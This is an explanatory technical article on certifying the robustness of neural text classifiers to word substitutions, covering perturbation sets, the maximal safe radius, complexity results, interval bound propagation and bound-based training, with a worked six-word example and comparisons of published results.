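# Certifying the local robustness of text classifiers with verified lower bounds and attack-based upper bounds

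## Text classifiers, word substitutions and the maximal safe radius

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed number of categories. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories by topic, or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most current text classifiers are neural networks, and as with image classifiers, a small change to the input that a human would hardly notice can change the output. In text, this change is usually a word substitution, which replaces a word with a near-synonym.

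A classifier is locally robust at a given text if no allowed change to that text alters its label. Formal verification proves that no change up to a certain size flips the label, which gives a lower bound on the largest change the classifier withstands. An adversarial attack searches for a change that does flip the label, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The exact value lies between the two bounds and usually takes too much computation to find.

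*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example of a word substitution changing a classifier's prediction. A network trained on film reviews correctly classified as negative a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". When an attack replaced "found" with "discovered", the network classified the review as positive.

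### From words to a label

Networks compute with numbers, so the first step is a lookup. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for the word inside the classifier, often 50 to 300 numbers long. A text of m words becomes a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of such vectors, with padding if the network expects a fixed length. In the notation of La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, a network N turns this sequence into one score per category, and the label c is the category with the highest score:

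c = argmaxᵢ Nᵢ(x).

The margin is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest other score. The label stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so we can check whether the label changes by checking the sign of the margin.

The classifier turns embeddings into scores through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. The most common such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Work on text commonly uses three arrangements of these layers.

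A convolutional network (CNN) slides a set of filters along the text, each covering a window of a few consecutive words. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives a filter's output at one window as φ(w·v + b), where v concatenates the embeddings in the window, w and b are learned parameters, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. In the first layer, changing a word affects only the windows that contain it.

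A recurrent network processes the words in order and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each word to the next, so a change to the first word passes through every later step. The usual kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gates multiply computed numbers together to control how much of the old state is kept. La Malfa and colleagues saw the effect of word order in the LSTMs they tested, which tolerated less change in the first words of a text than in later ones. CNNs showed no such trend.

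Transformers compare every word with every other. Dot products between the words' vectors give raw scores, and a function called softmax turns these into positive weights that sum to one. Each position then receives a weighted average of the others, so changing one word can affect every position within a single layer. BERT is the most common transformer in this literature. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tests a version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

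### Perturbation sets

A robustness claim means little without a defined perturbation set, which contains all the changed inputs for which the claim is supposed to hold. Text has several possible perturbation sets, and a radius proved for one does not apply to another.

One option is to forget about words and work with the embeddings. Choose the positions I that may change and a distance ε. The ball around the text is then

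Ball(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x_I − x′_I‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i not in I }.

The subscript p selects a way of measuring distance. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change in any single coordinate. La Malfa and colleagues use both.

Another option starts from a list. For each position i, a substitution set S(x, i) names the words allowed there, including the original. The perturbation set contains every combination of them:

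B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }.

The number of variants of a text is the product of its list sizes. Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ variants per film review in their data and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, which is too many to check one at a time.

The lists come from heuristics, and not every entry keeps the meaning of the sentence. Jia and colleagues took up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in an embedding designed to keep antonyms apart, then dropped candidates that made the text much less probable under a language model. Yang and colleagues took up to five synonyms per word from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and ranked them by the similarity of their embeddings. The lists depend only on the original text, so the set of allowed substitutions stays fixed during the search. A set that shifts is hard to define and even harder to prove anything about. In the earlier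 attack that Jia and colleagues built on, each replacement changed which replacements the attacker could make next, and a word could change several times, drifting away from its first meaning.

Giving interchangeable words the same embedding would ensure that swapping them changes nothing, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings, because word similarity is not transitive. When Jia and colleagues merged every word with its neighbours, and those with their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

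A third perturbation set limits how many words change. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of word positions at which they differ. Keeping only the variants within distance r gives

Ω_r(x) = { x̃ ∈ B(x) : x̃ differs from x in at most r positions }.

The limit makes the set much smaller. For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word, B(x) has 6²⁰ members, about 3.7 quadrillion, and Ω₂(x) has 4,851.

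Hamming distance is defined only for texts of equal length. Edit distance also handles texts of different lengths, because it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. It allows a dropped "very" or an added "really", which all the sets above exclude. Jia and colleagues list word insertions and deletions as future work.

The ball and the lists differ in more than size, because a list contributes isolated points and a ball is a continuous region. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with the original word at (0, 0) and its two substitutes at (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9). The smallest axis-aligned box around these points runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 0.9 in the second. It contains the three words and infinitely many other points. Its far corner, (1, 0.9), is not a word, and a network might label that corner differently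 while labelling all three words alike. A proof that the label is constant over the whole box therefore covers the words, but a different label at the corner does not show that either substitute changes the label. Yang and colleagues criticize verification over continuous regions on the same grounds, because a model can fail there and still be robust to every real substitution.

A ball around the original word can also contain some of the listed substitutes and miss others. In the same toy example, a ball of radius 1 contains the substitute at (0.3, 0.9), which is 0.95 away, but misses the one at (1, 0.2), which is 1.02 away.

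### The maximal safe radius

The maximal safe radius, R, is the largest distance within which no allowed change flips the label. The smallest distance at which an allowed change flips the label, d*, marks the same boundary from the other side. When distance is the number of words changed, d* is the fewest word changes that flip the label.

In embedding space, the upper limit of the safe radii and the lower limit of the flipping distances are both equal to the distance from the text to the nearest point of the decision boundary, the surface on which the margin is zero. This is because a ball centered on the text crosses that surface exactly when its radius is larger than this distance.

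Word counts move in whole steps, which separates them by one. If d* = 2, then some pair of replacements flips the label and no single replacement does. No text has one and a half words changed, so the largest safe count is 1. In general

R = d* − 1.

If no combination in the list flips the label, d* does not exist and R is simply the number of positions that may change.

An attack that flips the classification after d word changes proves R ≤ d − 1, whereas a flip at distance d in embedding space proves only R ≤ d. Definitions of a flip also vary. Yang and colleagues compare the output with the correct label, while La Malfa and colleagues compare it with the network's prediction on the original text. The two definitions are equivalent when the network classifies the original text correctly.

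A lower bound is a radius proved safe, so R is at least that large. A single text that flips the label gives an upper bound on R. La Malfa and colleagues illustrate both bounds with replacements for the word "strange". The embedding of "odd" lies inside the proved radius, so substituting it cannot change the label. The embedding of "timeless" lies between the two bounds, so they don't settle whether substituting it would change the label.

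A verifier, the program that computes a lower bound, is sound if it never reports an unsafe region as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it determines whether any given region is safe. Most verifiers for text classifiers are sound but incomplete because they use a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. If the margin is positive throughout this set, it is positive for every input in the region. But a negative margin somewhere in the set may come from an output that no actual input produces, so the verifier cannot conclude that the region is unsafe.

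Another way to obtain a certificate is to use a smoothed classifier, which outputs the majority vote of a base model over randomly altered copies of the text. The voting makes some guarantees possible, but they apply to the smoothed classifier, and the base model's radius remains unknown.

### An example with six words

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, so a small example will serve for comparing methods. A text has six words, A to F, and each has exactly one substitute. The classifier has four intermediate values z₁ to z₄, and its margin is

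margin = ReLU(z₁) − 2 ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) − ReLU(z₄) − 0.5.

For the original text z = (3, −2, 5, 5), which gives a margin of 3 − 0 + 5 − 5 − 0.5 = 2.5. The substitutions act as follows:

| Word replaced | Effect | Margin after this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | lowers z₁ by 1 | 1.5 |
| D or E | raises z₂ by 2 | 2.5 |
| F | raises z₃ and z₄ by 2 each | 2.5 |

No single replacement flips the label, and of the fifteen pairs, only replacing D and E does. Replacing both raises z₂ from −2 to 2, which changes the term −2 ReLU(z₂) to −4 and lowers the margin to −1.5. Every other pair leaves a margin of at least 0.5. So d* = 2 and R = 1.

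The example is difficult for both attacks and verifiers. Replacing D and E together flips the label, but replacing either alone is harmless because it only raises z₂ to zero. A search that scores words one at a time would therefore select neither. Replacing A, B and C also flips the label, with a margin of −0.5, but that takes three changes and proves only R ≤ 2. Replacing F moves z₃ and z₄ by the same amount and the effects cancel, although a verifier that bounds z₃ and z₄ separately will miss the cancellation. Later sections run the methods on this text, for which R = 1.

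### Robustness over a whole test set

R belongs to one text. To compare classifiers, researchers fix a perturbation set and ask what share of a test set the model handles correctly under every change in it. That share is the true robust accuracy, and two measurable quantities enclose it:

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Verified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and a sound verifier proves robust. It can be too low, since the verifier may fail to prove that a robust text is robust. Accuracy under attack is the share still classified correctly after a given attack. It can be too high, since the attack may miss a substitution that changes the prediction.

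The gap between the lower and upper bounds depends heavily on the model. On 1,000 film reviews, Jia and colleagues verified an accuracy of 74.2% for a CNN trained specifically to be provably robust, and its accuracy under their attack was 75.0%, so the true figure is known to within a point. When they instead trained the same architecture on copies of the reviews with random word substitutions, the verified accuracy was 0.3% and the accuracy under attack was 35.2%, and the true figure could be anywhere between the two. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound, or a tighter verifier might raise the lower bound, but it is impossible to tell which from these two numbers alone.

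The experiments mostly use six public datasets. The average lengths below come from Yang and colleagues for IMDB, MR and SNLI, and from La Malfa and colleagues for SST and AG News.

- IMDB: film reviews, positive or negative, about 215 words each.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: short excerpts from film reviews, positive or negative, about 17 words.
- MR: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words.
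- AG News: news items in four topic classes, about 37 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses, labelled by sentiment.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers usually change only the second sentence, about eight words long.

A 215-word review offers an attacker many more combinations of word substitutions than an eight-word sentence, but its label also tends to depend on more words.

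### Four problems and their complexity

Yang and colleagues distinguish four tasks that are often grouped under "robustness": finding any flip, finding the smallest flip, proving that no flip exists, and counting the flips. An attack that finds a flip accomplishes only the first task and gives an upper bound on R. The smallest flip gives d* exactly. A proof that no flip exists within some radius gives a lower bound on R. The count measures how common flips are beyond the safe radius.

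Four classes from complexity theory describe how difficult these questions are. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a flip exists is in NP because the changed text is such evidence, and it can be checked by running the classifier on it once. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such evidence. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class.

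*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses closely related problems for specific models. The paper is about explanations, but its setting fits word substitution well. Its inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and a text in which each word has one possible substitute can be written as such a string, with 0 for the original word and 1 for its substitute. The distance between two inputs is the number of positions where they differ.

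| Problem | General class (Yang and colleagues) | ReLU networks (Barceló and colleagues) | Linear models (Barceló and colleagues) | The six-word text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flip | in NP | NP-complete | polynomial | e.g. A, B and C |
| Find the smallest flip | NP-hard | NP-complete, as the question "is there one within k changes?" | polynomial | D and E |
| Prove there is none | in coNP | coNP-complete | polynomial | true within one change, false within two |
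| Count the flips | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-complete | 22 of 64 variants |

In the two middle columns, the entries for finding a flip follow from those for proving there is none, since each question is the negation of the other. Of the 22 variants that cause a flip, 16 replace both D and E, and the other 6 replace A, B and C and at most one of D and E.

Finding the smallest flip is easy in a linear model because each substitution changes the margin by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words. One can sort the substitutions by how much each lowers the margin and apply them, largest first, until the label changes. This method does not work in general for ReLU networks because the effect of one word can depend on another, as with D and E.

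ReLU units can compute logical operations. On inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and", since it is 1 only when all n inputs are 1. Barceló and colleagues use these two operations to turn any logical formula into a network of about the same size. Suppose each variable is a word with one substitute, and the label flips when the formula is true. Then finding a flip means finding values that make the formula true, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Counting flips means counting satisfying assignments, which explains the last row. Counting is hard even for linear models, because counting the solutions of a knapsack problem reduces to it. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) also proves that counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard for neural networks.

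For continuous regions, papers on maximal safe radii usually cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof, though they did not doubt the conclusion. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed an input and checked it, but they did not show that a suitable input can be written down briefly, which needs an argument because real numbers can have endless digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLU units are active, meaning which have an input of at least zero. Once these are fixed, the whole network is linear, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. This difficulty does not arise when substitutions come from a list of words, because the changed text is always short enough to write down.

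### What NP-hardness does and does not rule out

If P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no verifier can be sound, complete and polynomial-time on every ReLU network and every text. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks only four units wide.

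Verification is easier with few ReLU units when the region is continuous. With k units there are at most 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive units, and each pattern requires one linear program, so Sälzer and Lange get a polynomial algorithm whenever k stays below a fixed number. The six-word classifier has four units and hence at most 16 patterns. This advantage can disappear when replacements come from a list of words. Lei and colleagues proved that choosing the best m replacements is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers, by a reduction from the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target t. Two ReLU units are enough to encode this problem. Suppose replacing word i adds the whole number aᵢ to a running sum s, and the margin is |s − t| − 0.5, where |s − t| = ReLU(s − t) + ReLU(t − s). The label then flips exactly when the chosen numbers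 add up to t.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that even after adding a little random noise to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. This counts against one version of the idea that the hard cases depend on weights that line up too perfectly to occur in practice. The proof builds networks whose safe and unsafe versions differ by a gap that grows with the size of the network, so the noise almost never closes it.

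These are all worst-case results, which limits what they imply about a particular sentiment classifier. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard, and Barceló and colleagues list the worst-case focus as a limitation of their analysis. A trained network may have structure that a verifier can exploit, but there is no guarantee that it will. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that the running time of brute-force enumeration has essentially the best possible dependence on the input dimension, and that practical tools therefore need heuristics, special architectures or training methods that make verification easier.

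*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) notes that complexity research has dealt mainly with piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU. The gates of an LSTM and the softmax of a transformer involve exponentials, so the ReLU results do not automatically transfer to these models when the allowed changes form a ball around the embeddings. The exponentials make little difference when substitutes come from a list of words, because checking whether a given substitution flips the classification still takes one run of the classifier.

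Even when R is too hard to compute exactly, it can still be bounded from below and above, though in general there is no guarantee of how close the bounds are to R. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of roughly ln n of the true ℓ₁ distance, where n is the number of neurons. The ℓ₁ distance adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. The same paper also gives fast algorithms that work well on networks small enough to solve exactly. Their lower bounds came within a factor of two to three of the true distance and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time needed for the exact solution.

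Greedy attacks also have a guarantee, under certain conditions. A greedy search makes the most damaging remaining replacement at each step. Lei and colleagues proved that, for simplified CNNs and recurrent networks, m greedy replacements reach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best score for the target label that any m replacements could achieve. The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement adds less when others are already in place. D and E violate this assumption, since the second adds far more after the first. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) shows that real models can violate it too, with a counterexample from BERT on IMDB. Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit how many more words the greedy search may change than the minimum needed to flip the label, because it covers only the score reached with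 m replacements.

Limiting the number of changed words is the only parameter restriction that always makes the problem easier. Yang and colleagues note that for any fixed limit r, there are only polynomially many variants with at most r changed words, so a computer can in principle try them all.

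## Lower bounds from intervals, and training a model to be provable

Interval bound propagation proves a lower bound without running the classifier on every variant of a text. The median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants, too many to check one by one. The method instead computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, and these limits hold for all texts in the perturbation set. It uses each layer's limits to compute the next layer's, ending with limits on the margin. If the lower limit on the margin is positive, no text in the set changes the label.

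Researchers first used the method on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues applied it to text in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. Both groups also trained their networks so that the calculation would succeed, because it almost always fails on ordinary networks.

### From the word list to the margin

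The calculation starts with a box around the embeddings of the allowed words. Write φ(w)ⱼ for coordinate j of the embedding of word w. For position i of the text, the limits on that coordinate are

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

For the earlier toy words at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9), these limits give the box from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9).

An affine layer computes weighted sums, z = a·v + b. Such a sum is largest when every positive weight multiplies an upper limit and every negative weight multiplies a lower one. It is convenient to work with the centre and half-width of the interval:

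μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b, r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2, and z lies in [μ − r, μ + r].

Here |a| is the vector of absolute weights. With weights (1, −1) and b = 0.5, the toy box gives μ = 0.55 and r = 0.95, so z lies between −0.4 and 1.5. The three words themselves give z values of 0.5, 1.3 and −0.1. The interval is wider than the range of these values because the box includes corners that contain no word.

The next rule covers functions that never decrease as their input grows, such as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh. Applying the function to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval, so ReLU turns [−0.4, 1.5] into [0, 1.5].

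These rules are sufficient for a CNN. For the products in an LSTM's gates, Jia and colleagues added another rule. The extreme values of a product always lie among the four products of the endpoints. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4] these are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies in [−4, 8]. Attention scores are dot products, which are sums of such products. For the softmax that follows, the weight on position c is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits:

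upper limit = exp(u_c) / ( exp(u_c) + Σ_{j≠c} exp(ℓⱼ) ).

The lower limit on a weight uses the lowest score for its own position and the highest scores for the others. If two positions both have scores between 0 and 1, each weight can reach about 0.73. The separate limits allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, even though the real weights sum to one.

At the output, the lower bound on the margin is the lower bound on the predicted class's score minus the highest upper bound among the other classes' scores. The intervals are a relaxation, so the verifier is sound but incomplete.

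### Limiting the number of changes

The box allows every word to change at once. That suits B(x), the set of all combinations, but it gives a loose bound when only a few changes are allowed. Even a box around only the texts with a single change has a corner where every word has changed. In the six-word example, this box has z₁ in [0, 3], z₂ in [−2, 2], and z₃ and z₄ in [5, 7], which gives a lower bound on the margin of 0 − 4 + 5 − 7 − 0.5 = −6.5. The lowest margin that any single replacement produces is 1.5.

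Huang and colleagues start from a tighter region. They take the original text and the M texts that differ from it by one substitution, and form the convex hull of these M + 1 points, the smallest region without dents that contains them. They call it a simplex. For up to δ substitutions, they move each corner δ times as far from the original text x. If p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th text with one substitution, the new corner is

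z⁽ᵐ⁾ = x + δ·(p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x).

The stretched simplex contains every text with k ≤ δ changes at different positions. Such a text equals x plus k of the displacements p⁽ᵐ⁾ − x, each of which is 1/δ of the displacement from x to a stretched corner. The text is therefore a weighted average of corners, with weight 1/δ on each of the k stretched corners and 1 − k/δ on x.

To find the limits after the first layer, they run each corner through that layer and record the smallest and largest value of every unit. These limits are exact for the simplex, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes at corners and a monotone function preserves their order. In the toy embedding, the limits are [−0.1, 1.3], which is the range of the words, whereas the box gave [−0.4, 1.5]. From the second layer on, they use the ordinary interval rules.

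The construction works equally well for characters. Huang and colleagues gave each character an embedding and let it be replaced by one on a neighbouring key, as in a typing error. For words, they used synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, that had the same part of speech as the original word.

Stretching has the drawback of including points that no allowed text can reach. With δ = 2, the corner for word F in the six-word example has z₃ = z₄ = 9, as if someone had replaced F twice, but no text with two changes raises either value above 7.

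### The six-word text at one change

For one replacement, the simplex gives these limits:

| Value | Limits | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| z₂ | [−2, 0] | [0, 0] |
| z₃ | [5, 7] | [5, 7] |
| z₄ | [5, 7] | [5, 7] |

The lower limit on the margin takes the smallest value of each term with a plus sign and the largest of each term with a minus sign:

2 − 2·0 + 5 − 7 − 0.5 = −0.5.

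The proof fails even though no single replacement flips the label, so intervals certify a radius of only 0 for this text, whose true radius is 1. The failed proof also doesn't produce a counterexample.

The calculation combined z₃ = 5 with z₄ = 7, but no text can produce this pair because the two values are equal in all 64 variants. Restoring this equality by setting ReLU(z₃) − ReLU(z₄) to 0 gives 2 − 0 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is exactly the lowest margin that a single replacement can cause. Ignoring the equality therefore accounts for the whole error of 2. Linear bounds can preserve such relationships because they describe each value as a function of the inputs, but they require more computation.

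### Why intervals widen with depth

The same loss happens at every layer, and the errors multiply. Suppose two numbers p and q each lie in [−1, 1]. One layer computes their sum s = p + q and their difference d = p − q, which both lie in [−2, 2]. The next layer computes (s + d)/2, which equals p, but the interval rule returns [−2, 2], twice the width of p's original interval. Ten such pairs of layers make the interval 1,024 times as wide. ReLU units between the layers would not prevent this if the biases kept all their inputs positive.

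This comes from the |a| in the half-width formula, which makes the contributions of different inputs always add up, even where the real ones would cancel.

Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks, with one convolutional layer and few or no further hidden layers, and expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. An LSTM is harder because its state passes through one step per word. The LSTM had the lowest verified accuracy of the three kinds of network that Jia and colleagues trained on film reviews.

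An interval bound can still be useful after many steps. Jia and colleagues built an artificial task in which an LSTM reads three to ten words and decides whether the first and last are the same, while an attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training the LSTM on the interval bound, they verified all 1,000 test sequences. The LSTM had learned to carry the first word through the sequence unaffected by the words in between. These sequences are still far shorter than a typical film review.

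### Training on the bound

The limits are ordinary functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve them just as it improves accuracy. Both 2019 papers add a second term to the usual training loss:

L = (1 − λ)·(loss on the original text) + λ·(loss at the interval limits).

The second term is the loss the network would have if the correct class scored its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. No text in the perturbation set can have a higher loss. Jia and colleagues ended training with λ = 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for SNLI, and Huang and colleagues with 0.75. (Both papers use the letter κ, but in the first it is the weight λ above and in the second it is 1 − λ.)

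The six-word classifier shows how this narrows the intervals. The terms ReLU(z₃) and −ReLU(z₄) cancel on every variant but still lower the interval bound. Training on the bound would push their weights towards zero. Setting both weights to zero raises the bound for one replacement from −0.5 to 1.5 without changing any variant's margin. In a real network, the cancelling terms may carry useful information, and removing them can reduce accuracy.

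Training can also rearrange the embeddings. Jia and colleagues passed fixed, pre-trained word vectors through a trainable layer before drawing the boxes, which let the network move substitutes closer together or align them with the axes. Without this layer, none of their CNNs exceeded 52.2% verified accuracy on the development data. With it, the boxes were narrower than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training.

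Huang and colleagues tested the effect of embeddings more directly. They replaced the standard vectors with counter-fitted ones, which are adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The share of examples that intervals could verify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a network with ordinary training.

The schedule starts with an easy problem and makes it harder. Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word by a factor ε, so ε = 0 leaves only the original word and ε = 1 gives the full box. They increase both ε and λ linearly from zero to their final values over the first 20 to 50 epochs, depending on the model, then continue training with both fixed. Huang and colleagues also increase λ linearly from zero.

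It is unclear how much the gradual start helps, because its effect varied with the model and with how λ was set. Using full-size boxes from the beginning lowered verified accuracy on development reviews from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM. When λ was also held at its final value throughout, the LSTM recovered to 62.0%, but the CNN fell to 65.3%. The CNN did best, at 74.5%, when the boxes grew and λ stayed fixed.

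A network can also satisfy the bound by relying on words that have no substitutes. Because of this risk, Jia and colleagues deleted from the reviews every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of their substitution lists. This removes only some of the words without substitutes, since 24,389 words in the vocabulary have none either.

### What the 2019 experiments found

The table compares the main results. Jia and colleagues allowed every word with listed substitutes to change, and their "proved" figures were obtained with intervals. Huang and colleagues allowed at most three changes on SST and two on AG News. These limits keep the number of variants small enough to check every one, so their "proved" figures come from that check and are the true robust accuracy. A dash marks a clean accuracy that the paper does not state.

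| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Proved | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jia and colleagues** | | | | |
| IMDB, CNN | ordinary | 89 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| | random substitutions | – | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| | interval | 81 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | interval | – | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| IMDB, LSTM | interval | – | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | ordinary | 83 | 2.3 | 40.5 |
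| | interval | 79 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| SNLI, attention model | interval | – | 72.4 | 73.7 |
| **Huang and colleagues** | | | | |
| SST, characters, CNN | ordinary | 79.8 | 10.3 | 36.5 |
| | adversarial | 79.0 | 25.8 | 74.9 |
| | interval | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, words, CNN | ordinary | 84.8 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
| | adversarial | 85.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| | interval | 81.7 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| AG News, characters, CNN | ordinary | 89.5 | 65.1 | 75.4 |
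| | adversarial | 90.5 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| | interval | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

Adversarial training searches for a damaging change at each training step and trains the model on it. On SST characters, the adversarially trained network kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose replacements, but enumeration showed that only 25.8% of the sentences were safe. Enumeration gives the true value here, so the 49-point gap is entirely due to damaging changes that HotFlip missed. For example, HotFlip failed to flip the prediction for "you've seen them a million times", although changing "seen" to "sern" flips it for one of the networks.

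Interval training closed most of the gap between the attack-based upper bound and the verified lower bound. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the two bounds were at most 2.3 points apart for every network trained this way, even though the perturbation sets were enormous. On the interval-trained CNN, the attack either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed, whereas on the other networks it often succeeded by changing many words. Of the reviews where the attack succeeded, the interval-trained CNN had originally given the correct class more than 70% confidence in only 14%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

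Huang and colleagues give the interval-verified shares only as curves. On AG News, the curve for the interval-trained network lies very close to the result of enumeration. They describe the interval bound as very loose for networks trained in other ways. A low verified accuracy on an ordinary network, such as the 0.1% in the first row, is therefore weak evidence of how robust the network is.

Interval proofs also take little compute. Jia and colleagues verified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic search attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. Enumeration took up to 1,436,026 runs of the network for a single SST sentence with three character changes, whereas an interval proof takes about as much compute as two runs, whatever the number of changes. Each training epoch, however, takes two to four times as long as usual.

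### The cost in clean accuracy

Wherever the table allows a comparison, the interval-trained network classifies unaltered texts less accurately than its ordinary counterpart. The loss is 8 points for the IMDB CNN and 4 for SNLI. Huang and colleagues, who used smaller perturbation sets, reported losses of between 1.9 and 5.6 points.

Other comparisons show larger losses. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use interval training as a baseline for CNNs and for bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text in both directions. The bidirectional LSTM falls from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topic classes.

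The interval-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues reached only 86% on its training reviews, less than the ordinary CNN scored on unseen reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help, so it does not seem to lack capacity. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. The suggestion of tighter bounds fits the six-word example, because an interval bound penalises a network for any cancellation between its units, even when the cancellation makes no difference to robustness. Lowering λ recovers some clean accuracy but reduces robustness.

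### Growth-bound training

Two later papers keep the idea of training on a bound but replace the intervals with limits on how fast the output can change. Bouri and Saoud call their version the growth bound matrix, or GBM. For a function F, it is a matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the partial derivative |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| everywhere in the input region. By the mean value theorem, changing the input by δ, now a vector of changes, can then move output i by no more than

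Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. Each epoch took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, compared with almost five minutes for interval training. The method also avoids the usual loss of clean accuracy on IMDB, where the CNN reached 90.2%, compared with 89.7% under ordinary training.

The follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), *S-GBT*, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the sensitivity itself changes. A three-way array T has entries Tᵢⱼₖ at least as large as |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ|, and the limit on the change becomes

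Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ||δₖ|.

For the same network, this guarantee cannot be tighter than GBM's, although the paper presents it as tighter. The first sum is already a valid limit, because M holds over the whole region, and the second sum can only add to it. The formula could improve on GBM if the first sum used only the derivatives at the original text, which are often much smaller than their maximum over the region. The second sum may still be useful as a training penalty.

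Both papers report a "certified robust accuracy", 84.3% on IMDB for GBM and 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers for S-GBT. These are accuracies under the PSO attack, which searches for combinations of substitutions, and are not proved. The first is for a bidirectional LSTM and the second for a CNN. Proving a figure would require computing the limit on the margin for each text and counting the texts where it stays positive. The matrices as defined cover only a single LSTM step or the convolutional part of a CNN, so the proof would also have to carry the limit through the rest of the network.

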